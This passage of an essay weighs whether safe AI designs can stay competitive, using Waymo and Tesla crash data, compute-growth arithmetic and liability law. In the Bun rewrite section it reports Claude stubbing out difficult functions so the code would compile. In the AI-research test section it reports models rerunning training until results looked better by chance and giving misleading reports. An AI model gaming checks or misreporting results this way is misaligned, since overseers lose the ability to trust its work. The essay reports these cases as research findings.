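Waymo has also changed how it uses its maps, and now treats them as one more input that helps when visibility is poor or a junction is complicated. Like the threat inputs in Stockfish, the maps save the learned system some work without determining its output.

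### Mobileye's safe distance

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers, has gone furthest in writing down what safe driving means. In 2017 its researchers published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that can constrain any planner, including a learned one. The best-known rule gives the minimum distance d that a car must keep from the car in front:

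d = v₁·t + ½·a·t² + (v₁ + a·t)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car, v₂ is the speed of the front car, and t is the time the rear car takes to respond. The rule assumes that the rear car might accelerate at up to a during that time and will then brake at b or harder. The front car might brake as hard as B. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

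Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 mph. If t is half a second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² too, the distance falls to 12.8 metres. The formula is the same in both cases, but in busy traffic other drivers will constantly pull into a 40-metre gap. Most of the safety tax therefore depends on the numbers people put into the formula.

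Better technology can reduce this tax without weakening the rule. With the original braking figures, cutting the response time from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds reduces the distance from 40 metres to 28. A better planner doesn't replace the rule, just as it doesn't replace the stopping rule at the cliff.

RSS also has rules about sideways distance, right of way and places where the view is blocked. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but the car can still be in one, for example if another driver runs into it from behind. The guarantee also assumes that the car detects what is around it, so a correct formula won't help if it fails to detect the car in front.

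### Crashes per million miles

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three crashes instead of about 58.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers left many real crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes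 involving several companies' vehicles, only 22% met that standard, even counting doubtful cases.

By this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on just two crashes.

The two analyses agree closely on how much Waymo reduces crashes that cause injuries, although their rates are far apart.

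| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | to June 2026 | 2021–2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

Waymo counts every alleged injury. It also raises the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues left out incidents that seemed too minor to report, and did not adjust for unreported crashes. The two methods give almost the same reduction, which is reassuring given how different they are. But the outside analysis still depends on Waymo's own mileage figures and on crash reports that companies write themselves.

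Some of the reduction also has little to do with how well the cars drive. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a driverless service is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than people do.

Fatal crashes are too rare for the smaller sample to provide much evidence about them. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in 50 million could easily be luck. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes, so Waymo's total of about three crashes with serious injury or death is somewhat better evidence.

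A buyer can't tell from this whether Waymo is safer than Tesla. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers the driverless mileage needed to calculate a rate. In April 2026, Electrek (2026) used Tesla's own data to put the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at three times the human rate, even with safety monitors on board. If Electrek's crash count includes the minor contacts that IIHS removed, the comparison overstates Tesla's relative crash rate.

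A fair comparison of Tesla and Waymo may soon be possible, but Tesla would have to publish how many of its miles had no supervisor and where its cars drove them. Over ten million miles, human drivers would have about 41 crashes by the IIHS standard and Waymo about 13, a difference large enough to detect.

### Who runs driverless services

Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities by April 2026, and hoped to reach a million a week by the end of the year. Tesla launched its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. A year later it had only about 20 active cars without supervisors, compared with about 3,000 Waymo robotaxis, according to Electrek (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was waiting for a rewrite of its software before expanding quickly.

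Tesla's service then grew fast. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James 2026) reports that the service's total distance without a supervisor rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September. For one week in October, Tesla covered more miles in Austin than Waymo, though *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert 2026) puts Waymo's nationwide weekly mileage at seven times Tesla's.

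By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 Cybercabs, its two-seat taxis without steering wheels or pedals, in Texas, but riders had logged only 518 of them (Hale, 2026, *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*). On 2 December Tesla announced ten million autonomous miles, though Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving. Cybercabs were then operating in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due to follow on 10 December. Waymo still led in paid driverless rides and cities served.

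Tesla and Waymo both came under federal investigation in 2026. ABC News reports in *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) that safety regulators opened a probe of the Cybercab a day after Tesla began offering rides in it. Holt (2026) writes in *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* that they are reviewing the process and data Tesla used to self-certify the vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Opening an investigation is not a finding of fault, so neither case is yet evidence for or against a design.

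### What the competition has selected

The history of driving software supports the first premise. Tesla discarded a large amount of working hand-written code, and Waymo replaced its specialised modules with a few large learned models. Waymo's change is the stronger evidence because the company has strong commercial reasons to defend an engineered approach, yet it describes the human assumptions in its old system as brittle.

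However, Waymo kept the extra sensors, the maps, the readable list of objects and the outside check, all of which people had designed. Most of what it discarded was human knowledge about how to interpret a scene and how to drive. This fits the distinction between structure that does the learned system's job and structure that does a different one.

The third premise, that people will choose the more capable system over the safer one, has less support here. Waymo, which runs the most driverless service, uses explicit checks. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He gave no figures, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

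Scale is a plausible reason for a company to pay for such checks. If a fleet drives four million miles a week, a dangerous error that happens once in a million miles will occur about four times a week. Twenty cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would make the same error about once a year, so a small service can seem safe without a safeguard that it would need at a larger scale.

A single visible failure can also end a programme. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues say these crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes. A robotaxi company therefore suffers much more of the damage from a disaster than the seller in the earlier example, whose product mostly harmed strangers.

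But Waymo's lead is weak evidence that its validation layer caused its success. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, years before Tesla switched to end-to-end driving, and it recently raised $16 billion to expand. It also uses lidar and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. A Tesla with Waymo's sensors and no validation layer might do just as well. A more informative test would compare one company's system with and without the layer, but neither company has published such a comparison.

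Safety and capability are also unusually hard to separate in driving. Avoiding crashes is part of driving well, so a customer who picks the more capable taxi will usually get the safer one too. The third premise concerns cases where safety and capability diverge, and Tesla's recent growth may provide one. If Tesla can offer cheaper rides by using fewer sensors, and passengers choose them despite a somewhat higher crash rate, the outcome will match the premise. If Tesla's crash rate is as low as Waymo's, that will instead be evidence that a learned system can be safe enough without much structure.

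General-purpose AI differs from driving in ways that make safety by design harder to sell. A self-driving taxi has one narrow job and can usually slow down or stop when something goes wrong, but there is no agreed safe action for an AI agent halfway through reorganising a company's accounts. People also know what a crash is and have counted crashes for decades, so a taxi company can show that it has fewer of them. Nobody has a comparable count of how often a chatbot gives a minister bad advice.

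Driverless-car companies also need permission in some places, including California, before they can carry passengers, and regulators can take the cars off the road afterwards. AI developers can usually release a general-purpose model without showing anyone comparable evidence. Driverless-car companies have also been able to learn from many small failures, with a few terrible ones along the way. If the first serious failure of a more powerful AI system could be catastrophic, buyers and regulators would have no equivalent of a crash record to consult before choosing a design.

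## How long a safe design must stay competitive

A safe general-purpose AI may have far less time to show that it works than Waymo's cars have had, or it may have to keep up with its rivals for much longer. The fourth premise is that learned systems will overtake a safe design before or during the critical period, when the choice of AI design determines whether a catastrophe happens. Sutton concedes that built-in knowledge helps at first, so a safe design could in principle stay ahead throughout the critical period and fall behind only afterwards.

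Such a lead could last for years. In the earlier example, the system with built-in knowledge stayed ahead until computation had grown about five-billion-fold, which takes nearly ten years at tenfold growth a year. But that system led because its built-in knowledge was useful for the task, and most safety structure doesn't help with the task. A safe design will therefore usually start somewhat behind, and its developers need to know how far behind it can be and still matter.

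### Three views of the critical period

Some people expect the critical period to be a short race, perhaps only months long, to build the first AI system that can take over AI research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating this research first, which gives them a strong incentive to remove people from the process. A safe design that arrived after the race would have little effect on the outcome.

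The speed of such a race depends on how much extra research effort improves AI software. Suppose that doubling all the effort ever spent on this research multiplies the software's efficiency by 2^r. Once AI systems do the research, progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reports that estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. He thinks a shortage of computation would probably prevent runaway progress, but still gives a roughly 15% chance of something like a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year. In a July 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell suggests that even with millions of automated researchers, the difficulty of dividing their work and recombining the results could hold back progress.

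If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, as in the slower of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the critical period covers many systems from many developers. A safe design would then have to stay competitive over successive generations of models. The choice of design would still matter in Sutton's long run, so a head start of a few years would not be enough.

The critical period may also have already begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. If this is the period that matters, the designs most likely to help are those that developers can add to their existing systems. Proof checkers and permission rules for agents can be added this way, but Scientist AI is still being built.

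### From a safety tax to a delay

Suppose a safe design needs m times as much computation as the best unsafe design to reach the same ability, and effective computation at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year. Effective computation is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a laboratory that doubles both has four times as much effective computation.

If the safe project has the same budget and software as the leaders, its ability today is what the frontier's was when effective computation was m times smaller. That was d years ago, where g^d = m, so

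d = ln m / ln g

If g is 10, a design that needs twice the computation is 0.30 years (just under four months) behind, and one that needs 100 times as much is two years behind.

Current estimates put g higher than 10. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Ho's best guess is that software progress contributes another factor of ten a year, with an 80% range of two to 50. Multiplying the two gives g = 50, with an 80% range of 10 to 250 if the fivefold figure is treated as exact.

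| Computation needed (m) | Delay if g = 10 | Delay if g = 50 | Delay if g = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 2.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 7.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 14.1 months | 10.0 months |
| 1,000 times | 36 months | 21.2 months | 15.0 months |

Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times the computation, which would put them 14 to 21 months behind at g = 50. The earlier figure of 13 to 20 years was based only on falling computing prices, but frontier developers also spend more each year and improve their software.

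Ho says the evidence for software progress is weak and that his guess could easily change. Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites several of about three to four times a year, which would make g 15 to 20 and put a design that needs 100 times the computation 18 to 20 months behind. Growth in computation may also slow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The leading laboratories' computation has been growing faster than the world's supply, but Epoch AI expects that supply to constrain them more once they use a much larger share of it. If training computation grew only 2.5-fold a year, g would fall to 25, and the same design would be 17 months behind.

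The formula also assumes equal budgets. If a developer has a tenth of the leaders' computation and its design needs twice as much to get the same results, it is behind by a factor of 20, or about nine months at g = 50. The design accounts for only about two of those months. A small nonprofit such as LawZero could therefore fall well behind mainly for lack of money, and observers might wrongly blame its design.

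A safe design must also be able to use other people's improvements. If effective computation grows 50-fold a year for the leaders but only 25-fold for the safe design, m doubles every year and the delay grows by about two months a year. Ho suspects that most software progress comes from better training data, which should also help a safe design if its developers can get the data. But companies spend billions of dollars on this data and have little reason to give it away.

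Some improvements help one architecture much more than another. Ho describes experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computation as the transformer at a small training budget, and 26 times as much at a budget 30 times larger. At g = 50, those gaps correspond to delays of about six and ten months. Extending the curves to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000 and a delay of two and a half years, though the researchers tested LSTMs only below 10^17 operations. A safety tax could also grow as training budgets increase.

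If a guardrail doubles the running cost of each answer, customers can have the safer system immediately, but at twice the price. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. At that rate, cheaper hardware alone would bring the price back to its original level in 1.7 years, but by then the unprotected system would also cost half as much.

### Gaps between existing models

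Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how far behind a useful system can be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when publicly available closed models first matched their scores on a combined index. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. At g = 50, these gaps correspond to safety taxes of 2.7 and 6.7 times the computation.

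Using a different index, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months from January to May 2026. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, so a design can be nearly competitive at most tasks but further behind at one that matters a great deal for safety. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the critical period happens inside laboratories, comparing public releases could make a safe design look closer to the frontier than it is.

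Amazon evidently thought a model six months behind was worth releasing. That is mildly encouraging for a safe design in a long critical period, but part of the appeal of an open-weight model is that a company can run it on its own computers and adapt it without asking the developer. A safe design sold as an ordinary online service would have to offer some other advantage to make up for the same delay.

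In a short race, the important gap is between the leader and its closest rival. A developer with a lead of L years can adopt a design that needs up to g^L times the computation before it loses that lead. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch AI's average open-weight gap of four months was eight points, so OpenAI's two-point lead corresponds to roughly one month. At g = 50, a one-month lead allows for about 40% more computation. OpenAI could not have kept such a lead with a design that needed twice the computation, unless Anthropic adopted one too.

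Faster progress would shorten these delays without making the safe design any more competitive. If software improved 100,000-fold in a year and computation still grew fivefold, a design that needed twice as much computation as its rival would be only 19 days behind. But it would still have half the rival's effective computation, and the rival could make as much progress in those 19 days as it now makes in two months.

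### When AI does the engineering

The formula leaves out the time it takes to build a safe design. At g = 50, an extra year of engineering sets a design back as much as a 50-fold computation tax, while 11 extra days set it back only as much as a 13% tax. Engineering speed is therefore very important, and AI systems have recently made some kinds of engineering much faster.

Sutton argues against built-in knowledge partly because it takes up researchers' time. If an AI system can build the structure instead, the work mostly requires computation. The rewrite of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, is a good example because its purpose was to make the software safer.

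Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the same mistakes before a program can run. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to translate Bun into Rust, and could not have fixed bugs or added features during that time. He says the team would never have done it.

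Instead, Sumner supervised up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, and they finished in 11 days for about $165,000. One copy translated each piece of code, and at least two others, which saw the code but not the first copy's reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong. The new version was 2% to 5% faster in benchmarks and fixed 128 bugs. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude, so it had an interest in the project's success, but it also uses the code in its own products.

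In this case, a safety improvement that nobody would have paid for had a negative safety tax once engineering became cheap. Cheap engineering should also narrow the gap between a safe AI design and a simpler rival. If the safe design needs nine months more engineering than the rival, and AI makes both projects 30 times faster, the difference falls to nine days. But a design that needs 100 times as much computation would still need it, so this mainly helps designs whose safety tax comes from the engineering work.

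Bun was unusually well suited to this approach because the old program showed exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could detect a difference. Even so, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude at first replaced some difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He had to change the instructions so that the reviewing copies rejected such workarounds. A new AI design has no old version to copy, and no tests can yet establish that it is safe.

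AI systems do much worse when they have to invent the method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to devise a new way to train language models after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent technique in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this technique.

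GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, adjusted for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their own reasoning included statements that this would inflate the results. Newer models that had probably been exposed to the human technique still did not match it, so carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty.

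This was one task, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes research tasks with easily verified results, on which agents now make progress, from open-ended research. On present evidence, AI can greatly reduce the work of building a safe design that people have already specified and can test, but it can't yet be relied on to invent one.

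Cheap engineering also doesn't answer Sutton's other main objection, because a rule about rooks limits a chess program's use of extra computation whether a person or an AI system wrote it. However, AI systems could rewrite the structure for every new generation of models, so it had less time to become outdated. Sutton might not object if an AI system discovered and replaced the structure by itself.

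### An early safe system as a bridge

A safe design may not have to stay competitive for the whole critical period if it can help people build its successor. Developers would first build a safe system that is good enough at research, even if it is too expensive to sell. They would then use it to look for cheaper safe designs and check proposals, and repeat the process with the improved system. Conjecture hoped to use its systems in roughly this way, and Leike thought a large performance tax could be acceptable for AI used in alignment research.

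Suppose the first safe system needs 100 times as much computation as an unsafe one and helps to find a safe design that needs only ten times as much. At g = 50, the delay falls from 14 months to seven. A later design that needs only twice as much would be about two months behind. The first step is the hardest, because unsafe systems would reach the same research ability 14 months earlier, and their owners could spend those months using them to improve capability. Using safe systems to find better safe designs therefore works best if the first one already needs little extra computation.

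An honest system might be useful before it is as capable as frontier models. Owen and Bye found that people had to check every result in their test because the models' reports were misleading. If a safe system reliably reported its failures, researchers could spend less time checking and try more ideas. This advantage would be greatest in safety research, where a false report of success might lead developers to build the next system on a method that doesn't work.

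The bridge would also work better if the leading laboratories waited. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on capability, based partly on how well their models predict text, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. At g = 50, a 14-month halt would let a design that needs 100 times as much computation catch up, if its developers could keep increasing their computation at the old rate. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes work on shared measures but points out that text prediction does not measure what a model gains from later reinforcement learning. Laboratories could stay within that part of the limit while their models kept improving.

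Even a successful bridge faces the objection that the developers of a safe system must keep their lead for as long as an unsafe one could cause a catastrophe, since rivals need to catch up only once. If rivals had a 10% chance of catching up each year, the chance that they would do so at least once in ten years would be about 65%.

Catching up also becomes cheaper with time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. Its forecast is a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% range from two to 200. At that rate, matching a system that took $1 billion of computation to train would cost $50 million a year later and $2.5 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Rivals can also train on a leading model's outputs. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early language model that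 kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training computation.

A single success by a rival matters less if people have used the safe system during its lead to verify critical software and strengthen other defences. An unsafe system that could have caused a catastrophe two years earlier may then no longer be able to. ARIA's turn towards resilience follows the same reasoning. But defences have to keep improving as unsafe systems do, and rivals that cost a few million dollars each could be too numerous for a safe design to outcompete them all.

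## Regulation, liability and the demand for assurance

A safe design only has to beat systems that are legal to sell and that customers want to buy, so a law or a contract can make it competitive without any change to its engineering. Suppose an unsafe AI agent costs a bank $1 per task and a safe one costs $2. The safe agent still wins if a regulator refuses to approve the unsafe one, or if using the unsafe one adds more than $1 per task to the bank's legal and insurance bills.

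Governments and buyers can create demand for assurance in four main ways. They can require a system to have a certain property, approve it before anyone uses it, make its developer pay for harm, or set conditions for insuring or buying it.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that turns down an applicant has to give its main reasons, at least on request. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders are not excused from this duty because their algorithms are too complicated to explain. That statement was only guidance, but the act itself imposes the duty.

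One way to choose the reasons, according to official commentary on the rules, is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. Suppose a loan requires 120 points, and an applicant gets 20 for payment history (the average is 45), 30 for existing debts (average 50) and 35 for time in their job (average 40). The lender would report payment history and existing debts, which are 25 and 20 points below average.

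A neural network with thousands of inputs has no such list of points. The lender can estimate one by changing the inputs and watching the score, but two methods of estimation may produce different reasons, and the law requires the lender to give the reasons that actually affected the decision. Complying with the rule makes an opaque model more expensive to use but adds almost no cost for a lender using a points system. If Rudin is right that readable models usually do as well on this kind of data, lenders give up little accuracy by using them.

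The rule still doesn't ban neural networks, and a lender may use one if it can get accurate reasons for its decisions from the network. Better tools for interpreting ordinary networks would remove the advantage that simple models have under the rule.

### Approval before use

US and European aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. The standard is stricter for software whose failure could do more damage. For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it and show that their tests exercise every decision in that code. For example, if a requirement limits how far the aircraft's nose may rise, an inspector can find the lines that enforce the limit and the tests that check them. Developers must justify or remove any code that serves no requirement.

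A neural network can satisfy much of DO-178C without anyone learning how the network behaves. The code that multiplies and adds is short, and a single run may exercise all of it. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no requirement corresponds to any particular weight. DO-178C doesn't prohibit learned software, but it was written for ordinary programs, so in practice it favours a particular architecture more clearly than any other rule discussed here.

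The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working on an alternative called learning assurance. Developers of a network that recognises runways, for example, would first specify the altitudes, weather, light and kinds of runway it has to handle. They would then show that the training data cover those conditions, test the network on separate data, and monitor in flight whether the camera images fall outside the specified conditions. EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist or work alongside people and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

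Engineered structure can make approval easier even where no rule requires it. If a simple, verified program can take over from a learned one, as in Sha's Simplex architecture, the learned program's failures are less dangerous and its developers may need less evidence that it is safe. A backup that slightly reduces performance could then bring the product to market years earlier.

Rules for cars focus less on how the software works. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which many countries use, sets minimum following distances, such as about 27 metres at 60 km/h. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An end-to-end network could meet either requirement. In Europe, manufacturers need approval before they sell a car, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and regulators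 step in afterwards, as they did with Tesla's Cybercab. The same network could therefore reach American customers first.

### When liability makes the safer design cheaper

In an earlier example, a buyer would pay only 1% extra for a safer system because most of the damage fell on strangers. If the buyer had to compensate them, it would pay up to 50% extra.

Compensation works less well for catastrophes. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for only 1% of it, and after a bad enough disaster there may be no courts to award damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed charging developers for such risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that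 the developer risked.

Suppose a company is choosing between two designs for an agent that runs industrial equipment. The fast design costs $100 million. It has a 10% chance of an accident that does $200 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The safer design costs $130 million, including sales lost to a later launch, and cuts the chance of the accident to 2% and of the catastrophe to 1 in 100,000.

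| Expected cost, $ million | Fast design | Safer design |
|---|---|---|
| Development, operation and delay | 100 | 130 |
| Damages for the limited accident | 20 | 4 |
| Damages for the catastrophe, up to $10 billion | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total under ordinary liability | 121 | 134.1 |
| Punitive damages | 99 | 9.9 |
| Total with punitive damages | 220 | 144 |

Under ordinary liability, the fast design is about $13 million cheaper. It creates an expected $100 million of catastrophic harm, but the company expects to pay only $1 million of that. The accident that would lead to damages has a 10% chance of happening, so the court has to add $990 million to the damages to recover the other $99 million on average. The same calculation adds $495 million for the safer design. With these additions, the safer design is $76 million cheaper overall.

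The result depends on how often victims can prove that the system caused their loss. If they succeed in only a quarter of cases, the fast design costs $130 million and the safer one $133.5 million. The company saves money by choosing the safer design only if victims succeed more than about 28% of the time.

Liability could push developers towards opaque agents, because if an agent writes down its reasoning, people who sue its developer may be able to use that record as evidence. An EU directive on defective products, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, partly deals with this problem. It covers software and lets courts presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

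Courts would also need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If their estimates in the example were a tenth of the true figures, the fast design would be cheaper again. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom exceed nine times the compensation. The award against the fast design, at about five times the compensation, would be within that limit, but a much greater risk of catastrophe would call for an award above it.

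The proposal also works only if dangerous systems cause small accidents first. If a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do something terrible, the courts would have no earlier case in which to make the developer pay for the risk. A developer can also move its staff and money to a country where foreign judgments are hard to collect. A government can still keep that developer's products out of its market, but this doesn't help if the danger comes from a model the company uses only internally.

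### Insurers and large buyers

Insurance can turn the risk of a future liability judgment into an annual premium. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, which gave owners a reason to maintain them before an explosion occurred.

Lower insurance premiums could similarly offset the cost of permission rules for AI agents, which roughly double the cost of a task in some designs. Suppose a bank runs two million tasks a year, at $0.50 each without the rules and $1 with them. The rules add $1 million to its annual costs. If an insurer charges $3 million a year to cover the agent without the rules and $1.5 million with them, the bank saves $500,000 a year by using them.

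Insurers had many boiler explosions to learn from, but they have much less experience with AI accidents and none with an AI catastrophe. They also cap what they will pay. Their prices will therefore reflect common, moderate losses much better than rare, enormous ones. Weil suggests requiring developers of dangerous systems to carry insurance, which would ensure at least some money to pay the damages in the example.

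A large buyer can ask for a specific design, but this has gone wrong before. In 1987 the US Defense Department began requiring most of its new software to use Ada, a programming language intended for reliable systems. It granted many exceptions and dropped the requirement in 1997, by which time other languages had more commercial tools and more programmers. Some aircraft makers kept using Ada because it suited their work. The language was useful for critical systems, but the Department had required it far more widely.

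### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law that bears on these designs. Developers of high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring systems, will have to manage risks, keep records, reach adequate accuracy and let people oversee the system. These duties concern what a system does and what its developer can document, and do not prescribe an architecture. They were due to apply from August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

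In the United States, most of the pressure so far has come from lawsuits and investigations. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. CBS News reported the same month that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models.

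A claim of deception depends on the gap between what a company promised and what it sold. The company can close that gap by making a safer product or by promising less. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to think carefully before they make voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell regulators. If every company follows this sensible legal advice, the public may hear less about safety while products become no safer. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has broken no promise.

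The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as continued self-regulation. The companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*) and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Audits could create some demand for designs that are easy to check, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has little reason to pick a strict one.

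Three bills in Congress would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Both bills would rely on independent organisations for testing.

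The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. This would cover dangerous systems that are never sold, which ordinary market rules miss. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

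A requirement for "meaningful" human oversight would probably help readable designs if regulators took it to mean that people can follow what the system is doing, but it would not help them if one person clicking "approve" was enough.

Most of the SAFE Act would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. At the rate of progress used in the previous section, a safe design that needs 100 times as much computation is about 14 months behind the frontier. Unsafe systems could therefore reach a dangerous level of ability, and the safe design could reach the same level, before the main rules applied to either.

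It is also unclear whether any of the bills will pass. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings on how companies test and monitor their models. But a bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers a light touch, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need at least 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate, and the SAFE draft has one Republican sponsor.

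### Limits on capability

A shared limit on capability would undermine the third premise, that people will choose the more capable system over the safer one, because nobody could offer a system above the limit. A safe design that reached the limit would compete on price and reliability with rivals that were no more capable.

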